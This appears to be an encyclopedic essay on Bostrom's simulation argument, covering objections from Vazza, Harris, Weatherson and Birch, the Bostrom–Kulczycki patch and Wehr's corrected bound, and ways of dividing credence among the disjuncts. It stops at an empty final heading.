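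The first disjunct is about civilizations in general, so applying it to humanity also takes a further step. Bostrom argues that if virtually no civilization at our level becomes posthuman, humanity almost certainly won't either, since we have no reason to think our species is specially protected. Evidence about our own situation could change this estimate. If astronomers discovered a giant meteor heading for Earth, we would put our risk above the general failure rate. Evidence that humanity is unusually safe would lower our estimate of the risk, but if one civilization in a million succeeds, that evidence would have to raise the odds of success a millionfold to give humanity an even chance. A low f_P might also reflect collapse or stagnation, so someone can firmly believe the first disjunct without believing that humanity will go extinct.

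### Whether simulations are physically possible

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that our universe could not be simulated from inside a universe with the same physics. If he is right about the simulations that Bostrom has in mind, N_I is zero. Under the holographic principle, the area of a region's boundary limits how much information the region can contain, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Vazza uses these two limits to calculate what it would take to store three different simulations.

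| What is simulated | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy in ergs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs, too little for the first simulation. The second would require turning all the matter in a globular cluster, a dense ball of stars, into energy, and roughly the same amount again for every step of simulated time. Vazza chose the third simulation's level of detail because physicists have detected very energetic neutrinos that pass through the Earth, and he argues that a coarser simulation would not match those observations. It would need only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but Vazza calculates that no physically possible computer, not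 even a black hole used as one, could run it at a workable speed.

In 2003 Bostrom had already called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible". In his 2025 FAQ he names Vazza and answers that critics who assume a complete simulation miss the point, because simulators have to include only what the people inside would notice. The two estimates of the computing required are for very different things. A single snapshot of Vazza's low-detail Earth contains about 10¹⁴ times as many bits as there are operations in Bostrom's higher estimate for all of human mental history. Under Bostrom's proposal, the simulators would only have to produce a plausible reading at a neutrino detector, without following the neutrino through the planet.

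Vazza does consider simulations of experience alone. According to the essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, he says in a single paragraph that keeping many people's experiences consistent would quickly take as much computation as simulating a planet once those people do experiments. The essay explains a commentary by Edge and Brown (2026) on Vazza's article. They object that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza responded in April 2026 that he stands by his view.

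Some experiments would be harder to fake than others. A simulator could invent a detector reading, but if people posed a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check, it would have to solve the problem or tamper with their beliefs. Bostrom accepts something like this for computers. He says simulators might have to represent them down to the individual logic element, and that simulating our machines could eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains. So Vazza is right that a convincing world takes more resources to simulate when its inhabitants can test more of it, but he has not shown that it takes anything like the amounts in his table.

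Bostrom also mentions that the simulators' universe might have different physics and allow much more powerful computers. Vazza's calculation leaves that possibility open, but the possibility cannot support the estimate of N_I, because the only evidence for that estimate is the physics we observe.

### Whether advanced civilizations would abstain

The second disjunct requires nearly all posthuman civilizations to develop in the same direction. Bostrom considers two ways this might happen. They might all come to regard ancestor-simulations as immoral because of the suffering inside them, although he points out that people usually think it good that the human race exists. A shared moral view would also have to be enforced effectively. Or posthumans might lose interest, perhaps because they would learn nothing from such simulations and could get pleasure with fewer resources by stimulating their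 brains directly.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, offers fear as a third reason for abstaining. Simulated civilizations might become posthuman and run simulations of their own, whose inhabitants might do the same. All these simulations would ultimately run on the computers of one unsimulated civilization, which have finite capacity. A civilization that starts a simulation might therefore overload the computers it runs on, or be switched off by simulators who want to prevent an overload. The philosopher Preston Greene had earlier described this danger as a termination risk. No civilization can be sure that it is unsimulated, so Harris concludes that they all have a strong selfish reason to abstain.

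Humanity's handling of nuclear weapons and climate change might suggest that civilizations do not reliably avoid risks to their survival. Harris replies that in those cases each state gains by acting in ways that harm everyone if all states do the same, whereas a civilization that refrains from simulating protects itself whatever others do. He adds that any civilization advanced enough to run simulations has survived a long time, which is some evidence that it takes such dangers seriously.

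In the annotated bibliography on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom answers that abstention would have to be almost universal. Suppose a tenth of civilizations become posthuman and each interested one runs a million simulations. If 99.9% of posthuman civilizations abstain, 99% of people are still simulated. The figure falls to 9% only if all but one in a million abstain. Individuals can also run simulations against the interests of their civilization, so a civilization that decides to abstain has to be able to stop its members from running them.

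Harris's argument is stronger than this reply suggests if fear also makes the exceptions more cautious. If one posthuman civilization in a thousand runs simulations, and each of these runs only a thousand, f_sim is again about 0.09. But N_I is an average, so a few reckless civilizations could raise it enormously. If one interested civilization in a thousand ran a billion simulations, the average would again be at least a million.

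The argument also has a circularity, part of which Harris acknowledges as an irony. Civilizations abstain because they might be simulated, and their abstention makes it unlikely that anyone is. A civilization that followed this reasoning to the end would therefore have less to fear from running simulations. It would still have a reason to abstain if even a small chance of being switched off outweighed what it hoped to gain, but that depends on what posthumans want, and we know very little about that. Harris gives a good reason to raise our credence in the second disjunct, but not to near-certainty, which would make the other two negligible.

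### Whether indifference is justified

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson accepts that simulated people will probably far outnumber unsimulated ones, but rejects the inference that "I am probably simulated". He argues that the bland indifference principle, if true, must be an instance of a more general rule about matching credence to frequencies, and he cannot find a version of that rule that is both true and strong enough to support the principle.

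Weatherson's main example concerns a woman who knows that over 90% of people are simulated. She also knows that she spent last night listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking beer, thinking about Bostrom and stubbing her toe. Weatherson defines a "suman" as an unsimulated person who has had such an evening or a simulated person who has not. Almost nobody else has had such an evening, so nearly all simulated people are sumans, and about 90% of all people are sumans too. If she matched her credence to the frequency in both cases, she would be about 90% confident that she is simulated and about 90% confident that she is a suman. But a simulated suman by definition has not had such an evening, so she would have to be at least fairly confident that she had not had one, even though she knows that she had.

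Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule will exclude "suman", even though it is obviously an artificial category. One can just as well start with "suman" and its opposite and define "simulated" in terms of them.

Bostrom (2005), in *The Simulation Argument: Reply to Weatherson*, argues that Weatherson has misinterpreted the principle. According to Birch, whose own objection is discussed below, Bostrom agrees that the principle is reasonable only as a constraint on credences before a person considers their particular evidence. The example then loses most of its force. Suppose there are 900 million simulated people and 100 million unsimulated ones, and one person in 100 million in each group has such an evening. Before considering her evening, the woman can be 90% confident of being simulated and 90% confident of being a suman. Afterwards she should still be 90% confident of being simulated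 but only 10% confident of being a suman. These credences are consistent, because nine of the ten people with her evening are simulated and only the unsimulated one is a suman.

This calculation assumes that such evenings are equally common among simulated and unsimulated people. Weatherson's more lasting objection is that we are not justified in assuming this. Lacking a reason to think that our experiences are more typical of unsimulated people does not give us a reason to think that they are equally typical of both groups. The definition of an ancestor-simulation gives us some reason, since a simulation of a civilization's past would contain many ordinary evenings. It gives us less reason to think that the peculiarities of any one life are equally common in both groups.

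He also questions whether simulated and unsimulated people have the same evidence even when their experiences match. On an externalist view of evidence, a person who sees a real dagger has better evidence than someone with an identical experience of a simulated one. An unsimulated person would then have evidence of being unsimulated, and Weatherson concludes that such a person may rationally be very confident of it while knowing that most people are simulated. But the simulated majority would feel just as entitled to that confidence, and they would be wrong. An externalist can coherently reply that the simulated people's evidence is worse, but this doesn't help someone find out which group they belong to.

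### Trusting physics but not our hands

Bostrom's estimate of N_I relies on physics, which we know from observing the world around us. But his indifference principle requires that the same observations give us no evidence about whether that world is simulated. Birch (2012) objects in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* that Bostrom has to trust our evidence about the limits of computation while setting aside our evidence that we have physical hands, even though the evidence for hands seems at least as good. If we accept the evidence for hands, we already have reason to think that we are not simulated, and the indifference principle does not apply. If we set aside the evidence about computation as well, we have no reason to think that N_I is large.

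Bostrom's FAQ answers by considering both possibilities. If we are not simulated, our physics is reliable and the original argument applies. If we are simulated, he says, the third disjunct is true. The disjunction therefore holds either way.

This works for only one of Bostrom's two wordings of the third disjunct. Sometimes he says that we are almost certainly living in a simulation, and sometimes that almost all people are. If we were simulated, it would not follow that most people are. As Birch points out, computers in the simulators' world might be much weaker than we would expect from the physics inside the simulation, and simulating a single person might take a computer the size of a galaxy. The FAQ's reasoning therefore supports a disjunction with four parts: f_P is close to zero, or f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to 1, or we are simulated.

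Birch doubts that this weaker disjunction constrains our credence in being simulated. In his modified version of the DNA example, someone is told that 60% of people carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. This person learns only that if they are not a carrier, the fraction is 60%. Birch sees no reason why they should be at least 60% confident of being a carrier.

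In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Benja showed that their credence in being carriers should be at least 0.6 if they accept the original principle. The conditional they have learned can be true in two ways. Either the fraction is 60%, and their credence should be 0.6, or it is some other figure and they are certainly carriers. Any weighted average of 0.6 and 1 is at least 0.6. Birch conceded an error and restated his objection. He argued that the first case also requires the person to have received a true figure, which is more likely for non-carriers, so the credence in that case may be lower than 0.6. Benja replied that Birch was now rejecting the bland indifference principle itself, which already takes into account everything a person knows. To justify that, Birch would have to identify something that we observe and that almost no simulated people would.

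Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, rebuilds the argument so that it needs no evidence about the simulators' world. He asks what people would expect if they knew they were not simulated and could therefore trust their physics. Suppose they gave a 1% chance to a future with a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, counting only people who seem to live on something like twenty-first-century Earth. In a world with that future, a person is a million times more likely to be simulated than not. One percent of a million is 10,000, so if they no longer assume they are unsimulated, their odds of being simulated are at least 10,000 to 1. His argument goes further than Bostrom's, which leaves all three disjuncts open, and avoids Birch's objection because it needs the physics to be reliable only if we are not simulated.

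Weatherson's objection still applies. If our evidence includes the actual age and emptiness of the universe, not just their appearance, it favors our being unsimulated, since simulators would have little reason to create billions of years of lifeless space. Thomas admits that the available replies are weaker than he would like, but he points out that the size of the numbers matters. If this evidence were a hundred times more likely for unsimulated people, the odds in the example would fall only from 10,000 to 1 to 100 to 1.

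## The error in the simulation argument and its repair

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), by Bostrom and the mathematician Marcin Kulczycki, reports an error in the formula for f_sim, the fraction of people who are simulated. The formula counts both simulated and unsimulated people using H, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it reaches a posthuman stage, so H cancels out. But the two counts need different averages. Unsimulated people live in all civilizations, including those that never run a simulation. An ancestor-simulation reproduces the past of the civilization that runs it, so the number of simulated people depends only on the civilizations that run simulations. The formula is right only if the two averages are equal.

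They could easily differ. If a civilization develops quickly, relatively few people have lived in it by the time it becomes posthuman, while one that never becomes posthuman may go on adding people for a very long time. If quick developers run most of the simulations, each simulation contains few people, and the formula gives too high a value for f_sim.

### An example in which all three disjuncts are false

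The following example, constructed for the purpose, makes the error easy to see. One civilization of 10 trillion people never becomes posthuman. Another 99 civilizations of 1 million people each do, and each of them runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations. So f_P is 0.99, f_I is 1 and N_I is 1,000, and the formula gives

f_sim = (0.99 × 1 × 1,000) / (0.99 × 1 × 1,000 + 1) = 990/991 ≈ 0.999

Counting the people directly gives a very different answer. The average population of the hundred civilizations is about 100 billion, almost entirely because of the one large civilization. The formula in effect uses this average as the population of every simulation, although each simulation contains only 1 million people.

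| | Implied by the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| People in each simulation | 100 billion | 1 million |
| Simulated people | 9,900 trillion | 99 billion |
| Unsimulated people | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| f_sim | 0.999 | 0.01 |

In this example 99% of civilizations become posthuman, all of those run simulations, and only about 1% of people are simulated. All three of Bostrom's disjuncts are therefore false, although his argument was supposed to show that at least one is true.

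The formula can be corrected by keeping the two averages apart. Let r be the average population of the civilizations that run simulations, divided by the average population of all civilizations. If the civilizations that run simulations all run about the same number, then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I × r) / (f_P × f_I × N_I × r + 1)

Here r is 1 million divided by 100 billion, or one in 100,000, which cancels out the effect of the thousand simulations. If civilizations that run simulations instead have unusually large populations, r is greater than 1 and the original formula gives too low a value for f_sim. The argument fails only if r is small enough to offset N_I, and Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two independent ways to rule this out.

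### Limiting the difference in population

One repair adds the assumption that civilizations running few or no simulations do not have astronomically larger populations, on average, than those running many. Bostrom and Kulczycki use a factor of one million as an illustrative limit. The constructed example exceeds this limit because its large civilization has 10 million times as many people as each of the others.

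Bostrom and Kulczycki argue that the limit is generous. About 100 billion people have been born on Earth. If civilizations that run many simulations rarely have far fewer people than that, the other civilizations would need an average of more than 100 million billion people to exceed the limit. With a steady population of 20 billion, this would take five million generations, or about 100 million years. They think a species like ours would have died out or become posthuman long before then.

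This is convincing for a typical civilization, but the proof needs a limit on the average, and a few very large civilizations can raise an average enormously. Suppose one civilization in a thousand settled a million planets, kept 20 billion people on each for 100,000 years, and never became posthuman. These civilizations alone would bring the average to the limit. The assumption is still plausible, because it is hard to see how a civilization could settle a million planets without being able to build powerful computers, but it is less safe than the 100-million-year figure suggests.

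Bostrom and Kulczycki also mention that the doomsday argument could support the assumption, since our early position would be very improbable if vastly more people were still to come. They do not use this argument because they do not want to rely on it being sound.

### Reasoning from one's place in history

The other repair uses what people know about when they live. Even if some unsimulated histories contain far more people than any simulated one, most of those people may live in periods unlike ours. The argument therefore depends on how many people in our position are simulated.

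To make this exact, Bostrom and Kulczycki define a person's "computer age birth rank". The person born closest in time to the creation of the first processor that could run at 1 megahertz has rank 1, the person born next closest has rank 2, and so on. Suppose your rank is one billion. However long a history lasts, it contains at most one person with that rank, so a civilization with 10 trillion people counts for no more than a much smaller one.

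In the constructed example the rank has to be lower, say 1,000, because the small civilizations have only a million people each. If every civilization has one person of that rank, 100 unsimulated people and 99,000 simulated people have it. The simulated share is 99,000/99,100, or about 0.999, the same as the original formula gave. Someone with a rank of one billion would know that they lived in the large civilization and were not simulated, because none of the small civilizations has a billion people.

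The repair therefore requires that a substantial fraction of the histories that lead to simulations contain someone in our position. It also requires that such people not be vastly more numerous in the histories that don't lead to simulations, and that we have no other information showing that we are unsimulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki give an example of such information. Suppose we had reason to think that civilizations that ever run ancestor-simulations do so within a year of building their first 1-megahertz processor, and shut down any simulation whose inhabitants take longer. We built our first such processor several decades ago and still cannot run ancestor-simulations, so we would have evidence that we are not simulated.

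Knowing one's place in history also helps with some other faults in the formula, which Chalmers lists in his *Online Appendices for Reality+*. The formula assumes that everyone who lives before the posthuman stage has experiences like ours, and that every simulation covers a civilization's entire past. Both assumptions are probably false, but Chalmers thinks they change the result by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which doesn't matter if the argument has a large enough margin. A more serious fault is that the formula leaves out robots and unsimulated people with experiences like ours who live after the posthuman stage. If there were enough of them, most people with such experiences could be unsimulated even if civilizations survived and ran many simulations. Most people born long after the first computers would have a different birth rank from ours, but posthumans might also reenact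 their history with living people on other planets, and those people could believe they had our birth rank. The argument therefore needs the further premise that simulated people will greatly outnumber the reenactors. Chalmers thinks claims about physical resources can support this premise, but he still regards it as a substantive assumption.

### Wehr's bound

In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* (2017), R. Dustin Wehr of the University of Toronto reports further errors, which he found while trying to state the repaired argument in formal logic. The most important concerns what Bostrom and Kulczycki mean by a "significant number" of simulations, here called N. Their abstention disjunct is that hardly any posthuman civilizations are interested in running N or more ancestor-simulations.

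Their proof uses thresholds of 99%. The extinction disjunct is true if more than 99% of civilizations never become posthuman, the abstention disjunct if more than 99% of posthuman civilizations run fewer than N simulations, and the simulation disjunct if more than 99% of people are simulated. With a population limit of one million, the size that N needs to have can be worked out as follows:

1. Suppose the extinction and abstention disjuncts are both false. Then at least 1% of civilizations become posthuman, and at least 1% of those run N or more simulations.
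2. So at least one civilization in 10,000 runs N or more. For each one that does, there are at most 9,999 that do not.
3. Take the average population of the civilizations that run N or more as one unit. The others have at most a million units each on average. For each civilization that runs N or more, there are then at most 1 + 9,999 × 1,000,000 = 9,999,000,001 units of unsimulated people.
4. Each such civilization adds, on average, at least N units of simulated people. For the simulated to make up more than 99% of everyone, they must outnumber the unsimulated by more than 99 to 1. This is guaranteed if N is greater than 99 × 9,999,000,001 = 989,901,000,099.

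A "significant number" therefore has to be about 0.99 trillion. Wehr describes a case in which N is exactly 989,901,000,099 and all three disjuncts are false, which proves that no smaller bound is enough.

Bostrom and Kulczycki missed this because their appendix uses a different limit from their main text. The main text limits the difference in population to a factor of one million, but the proof limits it to N divided by one million. The two are the same only if N is a trillion. For smaller values, the proof assumes much more than the main text states. The proof works for any N of at least 9,900, but at 9,900 it requires the other civilizations to have, on average, less than a hundredth of the population of those that run many simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki do describe N as a very large number and point out how many simulations a single planet's resources would allow. Their conclusion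 follows from the limit in their main text if N is at least a trillion.

Wehr also corrects the reasoning from birth rank. Bostrom and Kulczycki ask what fraction of the histories that lead to many simulations contain people in our position, but not what fraction of the other histories do. The argument depends on the ratio of these two fractions, which plays the same role as the population factor. The correction makes little difference in the birth-rank example. No fraction is greater than one, so if at least half of the histories that lead to many simulations contain someone with our rank, the other fraction can be at most twice as large.

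In his other, more important correction to this repair, he argues that our evidence about our position should include anything that bears on whether our civilization will survive, such as the facts that we live on a single planet and that several nations have nuclear arsenals that could destroy it. If such conditions are more common in civilizations that die out, fewer simulated people will experience them. Suppose every civilization that runs few or no simulations goes through a period like ours, but only one in a thousand of those that run many does. The ratio is then 1,000, and N has to be about 990 million. Evidence of danger weakens the argument, but an N of a trillion would still be large enough.

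### Strict and loose readings of the same word

Wehr calculates that, for any population limit of this kind, N must be at least 989,901 times as large as the limit. Yet Bostrom and Kulczycki call the limit an "astronomically large factor" and N merely a "significant number".

Wehr objects that this wording makes the argument more persuasive. Readers asked whether almost all posthuman civilizations would decline to run a "significant number" of simulations may imagine a few hundred, and reject the abstention disjunct because they think it unlikely that so many civilizations would decline. But the proof requires rejecting it when the number is almost a trillion, and it is much easier to believe that hardly any civilization would run that many.

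He takes the name for this fault, "variability of strictness of standards", from the logician Douglas Walton, along with an example. The example is an argument that nobody should ever get married, because people should marry only if they can safely predict that they will stay compatible, and nobody can safely predict this. Both "compatible" and "safely predict" are vague. If a safe prediction has to be nearly certain, no couple can make one, but then the first premise is not plausible. If a reasonable expectation is enough, many couples have one, so the second premise is false. The argument seems to work only if the standard changes between the two premises.

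Wehr assigns numbers to the vague words, shows how large one must be compared with the other, and accepts that the corrected argument is valid. His criticism therefore differs from the tactic Walton describes in *The Argument of the Beard*, which is declaring an argument refuted merely because one of its key terms is vague.

Adjusting the wording cannot remove the problem. A larger population limit makes the population assumption safer, but it also raises N, which makes the abstention disjunct more likely. A smaller limit does the reverse. According to Wehr, one of the two authors privately suggested to him a limit of 1, meaning that the other civilizations have no more people in our position, on average, than those that run many simulations. With that limit, N falls to 990,000.

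In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom still calls the argument "basically sound" and cites the 2011 repair, but he keeps the phrase "significant number" without saying how large it is. Thomas also uses a vague word, "high", in his version of the argument, but it does no harm. In his conclusion, our odds of being simulated are at least as high as the expected ratio in his premise, so whatever number the reader takes "high" to mean in the premise also applies to the conclusion.

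### Whether a trillion simulations is too many

The bound does not make the simulations physically impossible. By Bostrom's higher estimate of the computation needed for an ancestor-simulation, a planet-sized computer could run a million of them every second. The table shows how long such a computer would take to run the required number, with all thresholds at 99%.

| Limit on the difference in population | Simulations required | Time on one computer |
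|---|---|---|
| None larger on average | 990,000 | 1 second |
| 1,000 times | 990 million | 17 minutes |
| 1 million times | 0.99 trillion | 11 days |
| 1 billion times | 990 trillion | 31 years |

Correcting Bostrom's multiplication error makes each of these durations fifteen times longer, so 0.99 trillion simulations would take about six months. That is still a very short time for a civilization that might last millions of years and own many such computers. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimates of computing power can therefore accept the higher bound.

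Setting N to a trillion changes the abstention disjunct more, because the disjunct can then be true even if no civilization abstains. If every posthuman civilization ran a billion ancestor-simulations and then stopped, the abstention disjunct would be true because none had run a "significant number". Most people would still be simulated. Even if only 1% of civilizations became posthuman, and each of the others had a million times as many people, there would be about ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim would be about 0.91. A reader who concludes from the trillion-simulation version that the abstention disjunct is probably true has learned very little about whether they are simulated. The corrected formula is more useful because it depends on the average number of simulations civilizations run and needs no threshold for a significant number.

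Wehr's own solution lowers the thresholds. He requires only that simulated people be a majority, assumes that people in our position are no more common in civilizations that run few or no simulations, and supposes that at least half of all posthuman civilizations run 200 or more. If 1% of civilizations become posthuman, there are at least 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1 simulated history for every original one. So either humanity has at least a 99% chance of being destroyed before the posthuman stage, or we are at least as likely as not to be simulated. As with Bostrom's first disjunct, "destroyed" has to include stagnation. This version needs no astronomical numbers, but its premise about how many posthuman civilizations run simulations is much stronger than Bostrom's, which requires only a small minority to do so.

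Wehr suspects that this premise is false. He gives versions of the two reasons for abstaining that Bostrom had considered: moral disapproval and too little to gain. He adds that critics and defenders pay too much attention to the energy needed to run many simulations and too little to the intelligent labor needed to design the first one. He thinks that even if superintelligent AI wrote the programs, someone would still have to specify in detail what they should do. In his FAQ, written eight years later, Bostrom instead assumes that superintelligent AI would invent details as needed and patch inconsistencies.

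If he is right about the labor, many civilizations may never run an ancestor-simulation. But a civilization has to do the design work only once, and each further run taklittle more than computing time. The labor of design is therefore a better reason to expect no simulations than to expect a few hundred, and it gives little reason to think that a civilization that had already run a billion would stop before a trillion.

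## Dividing credence among the three possibilities

Someone who accepts the simulation argument and its repairs still has to decide how likely each disjunct is. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that, since we know so little, people should divide their credence roughly evenly between extinction, abstention and simulation. His 2025 FAQ is less specific. In it he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a number, partly because doing so could suggest false precision. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the disjuncts and recommends giving each some non-negligible probability. A person who gives extinction 70%, abstention 20% and simulation 10% follows the 2025 advice but not the 2003 suggestion. Bostrom adds that people often find one disjunct obviously true but disagree about which, and he thinks many are overconfident.

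A person's credence in the third disjunct is different from the confidence in being simulated that it would justify if true. Bostrom sometimes states this disjunct as the claim that we are almost certainly living in a simulation. Chalmers points out in *Online Appendices for Reality+* that this does not follow from the premises. Almost everyone could be simulated without anyone knowing it. Someone who has a credence of one third that almost everyone is simulated, and thinks that otherwise hardly anyone is, should be only about one third confident of being simulated. The premises do support the conditional claim that we are probably simulated if nothing stops civilizations from creating simulated people in large numbers.

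Justifying the even split by indifference would require a broader rule than the bland indifference principle, and Bostrom noted that such rules face Bertrand's paradox. Suppose someone draws a chord of a circle at random. The chance that it is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which feature of the chord one treats as evenly distributed. The three disjuncts raise a similar difficulty.

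### Chalmers's estimate

In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of at least 25%. He explained the figure in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022). He is more than 50% confident that conscious, human-like simulations are possible. If they are, he thinks it more than 50% likely that a great many will eventually be created, since only some civilizations would need to create them. Multiplying the two probabilities gives at least 25%. He assumed that the two claims are roughly independent, but the calculation doesn't require this because his second estimate is already conditional on such simulations being possible.

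Chalmers's figure looks lower than Bostrom's one third, but Bostrom assumes that conscious simulations are possible. If Chalmers did the same, his figure would be at least 50%. If he gave each step exactly 50%, he would assign 50% to conscious simulations being impossible, 25% to their being possible but rare, and 25% to our being in a simulation. Extinction and abstention would share the 25% for "possible but rare", whereas Bostrom's even split gives them two thirds.

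In the interview *David Chalmers*, Doolan suggested that the book makes simulation likely. Chalmers answered that he would say only that we might be simulated and cannot rule it out. He also declined to call mass extinction more likely than a future with simulations.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, thinks that even 25% is far too high. One reason is that nobody has proposed a good motive for running such a simulation. Researchers could simulate just a small region for a short time, and running a world with as much suffering as ours for entertainment would be sadistic. The argument is supposed to use our own picture of the world to give us reason to doubt that picture, so he thinks it is much weaker when a defender has to say "who knows why they'd do it?" He also doubts that a computer could be conscious in the way we are. He favors the view that experience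 depends on large-scale electrical oscillations in the brain, and their exact timing, as well as on the firing of individual neurons, and a program could represent these oscillations without having them.

In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) replies that scientists would have a motive, since simulating universes with different laws would help them understand which universes are possible. On timing, he points out that brains are noisy, so human-like behavior cannot depend on perfect precision. Someone who gave only 10% to each of his two steps would still be left with 1%, which he considers enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

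The objection about motives supports the abstention disjunct, so it doesn't refute Bostrom's disjunction. Godfrey-Smith's view of consciousness is a stronger objection because it challenges an assumption of the argument. But he calls it the bet he would make and concedes that it may be wrong. His reasons could justify a credence well below 25%, but hardly one close to zero.

### Kipping's model

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer Kipping (2020) tries to calculate the probability that we are simulated, while allowing for the possibility that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants. He compares two hypotheses. Under H_S, a civilization in base reality (the one reality that is not simulated) runs such simulations. Under H_P, the "physical hypothesis", nobody does.

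If H_S is true, some simulated civilizations run simulations of their own. Each generation has less computing power than the one before, so eventually there must be a generation that cannot run any. Suppose the base civilization runs 10 simulations, half of the simulated civilizations in each generation run 10 more, and there are five generations including the base. The four simulated generations contain 10, 50, 250 and 1,250 realities, or 1,560 in all. Kipping counts realities instead of people, so the probability of being simulated under H_S is 1,560/1,561.

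He then gives each hypothesis a prior probability of one half, because he sees no initial reason to prefer either. The only evidence he uses at first is that we are conscious beings in some kind of reality. This is certain under both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at one half. The last step is Bayesian model averaging, which takes the probability of being simulated under each hypothesis and weights it by the probability of that hypothesis. With N simulated realities,

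P(simulated) = 1/2 × N/(N + 1) + 1/2 × 0

In the example this is about 0.4997. It approaches one half as N grows but never reaches it, because H_P contributes nothing and there is always one base reality under H_S. (Two sentences in the article swap the base and simulated cases, but the equations are clear.)

The limit of one half comes entirely from the prior. With a prior of 0.9 for H_S, the probability of being simulated would approach 0.9, and with a prior of 0.1 it would approach 0.1. Kipping acknowledges that the result depends on the prior and suggests that an even prior may be too generous to H_S, the more complex hypothesis. But he also calls one half the most generous probability anyone can give to our being simulated, and he has no argument against a higher prior.

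Surprisingly, the even prior also implies that if we somehow learned that we are not simulated, we would have to be almost certain that nobody will ever run such simulations. In the example, the probability of H_S would fall from 1/2 to 1/1,562.

Thomas's method can give a much higher figure. If there were a 1% chance of such simulations in an unsimulated world, and again 1,560 simulated realities for each base reality, the odds of being simulated would be at least 15.6 to 1, a probability of about 94%. An even prior for H_S and this 1% chance both sound modest, but they lead to very different results. Thomas's starting point is easier to estimate from evidence, but it leads to a high overall credence in H_S, which some readers will take as a reason to put the chance of such simulations far below 1%.

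### If humanity ran such simulations

Kipping repeats the calculation, adding the evidence that humanity has not run any such simulations. Under H_P this is certain, and under H_S it is true of about 90% of the realities in the example. The probability of being simulated falls slightly, to 0.47. Kipping infers that under H_S we cannot be the base civilization, because the base civilization runs simulations. This treats "not yet" as "never", since there was also a time before the base civilization ran its first simulation. The distinction makes little difference when each civilization runs many simulations, because the result is then close to one half either way.

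If humanity started running ancestor-simulations, H_P would be false. In the example, 156 realities contain civilizations that run simulations, and 155 of these realities are simulated. The probability of being simulated would therefore rise from about one half to 99.4%. Bostrom reached the same conclusion in 2003, arguing that creating our own ancestor-simulations would be strong evidence against extinction and abstention.

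Thomas argues that running simulations need not make it more likely that we are simulated, and Kipping's model shows why. Under H_S, the base civilization is certain to run simulations, but only about 10% of the simulated ones do, so learning that we run them is evidence that we are the base civilization. It also rules out H_P, which has a larger effect in the example, so the probability that we are simulated still rises.

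With other numbers, the probability that humanity is simulated would fall if it started running simulations. Suppose that each base civilization runs 1,000 simulations, but only one simulated civilization in 10,000 ever runs any. There is then about one simulated civilization that runs simulations for every ten base civilizations, and the probability would drop from almost one half to roughly 10%. This case is plausible. Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that simulators might save computing power by stopping simulated civilizations before they consume too much, in which case most civilizations would be simulated and would never run simulations themselves.

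### How the count changes an even split

Kipping merges Bostrom's first two disjuncts, extinction and abstention, because nobody runs the simulations in either case. The merger does no harm by itself, but an even prior then gives one half to simulation and one half to everything else. Bostrom's even split across three possibilities gives simulation one third. Both have the same evidence about extinction and abstention, so the difference comes only from how they list the possibilities.

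Other ways of listing the possibilities are just as defensible. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, also restate Bostrom's result as two options, but they do not give them equal probabilities. One is that nearly everyone is simulated. The other is that almost no one ever has access to enormous computing power, or that those who do devote almost none of it to simulating minds, or both.

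Chalmers makes the list longer. He uses the name "sim blockers" for anything that would prevent simulated people from becoming the majority, and he finds the line between Bostrom's disjuncts and his assumptions fairly arbitrary. He would put six sim blockers in the conclusion:

- extinction;
- a choice not to create simulations;
- the impossibility of intelligent simulated beings;
- the impossibility of conscious ones;
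- a lack of computing power;
- a policy of creating simulated beings that are not conscious.

He prefers to group these under two headings, which leaves three possibilities: we are simulated, human-like simulated beings are impossible, or such beings are possible but few unsimulated civilizations create them. He does not propose an equal split of credence in either version, but the table shows what one would give.

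| Division of the possibilities | Simulation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Kipping's two hypotheses | 50% | 25% |
| Bostrom's three disjuncts | 33% | 33% |
| Chalmers's three headings | 33% | 17% |
| Simulation and six sim blockers | 14% | 14% |
| Even odds on survival, then on interest | 25% | 50% |

Where a division puts extinction and abstention in one group, the table splits that group's share equally between them. In the last row, which follows the steps in order, civilizations have an even chance of reaching the posthuman stage, and those that reach it have an even chance of running simulations.

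Chalmers mentions a seventh sim blocker, that we are the only human-like civilization in the galaxy and happen never to create simulations. Adding it to the other six would lower simulation's share to one in eight. This blocker is more plausible than Bostrom's versions in one respect, because it requires only one civilization to die out or abstain, rather than nearly all of them.

The number of outcomes on a list depends on how its author grouped them, and is not evidence about which one will occur. An even split is reasonable only if the evidence supports each outcome equally, and that requires an argument. Estimating the probability of each step in order, as Chalmers does, is better because a reader who disagrees can then say which step is wrong and why.

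### An update on evidence of safe progress

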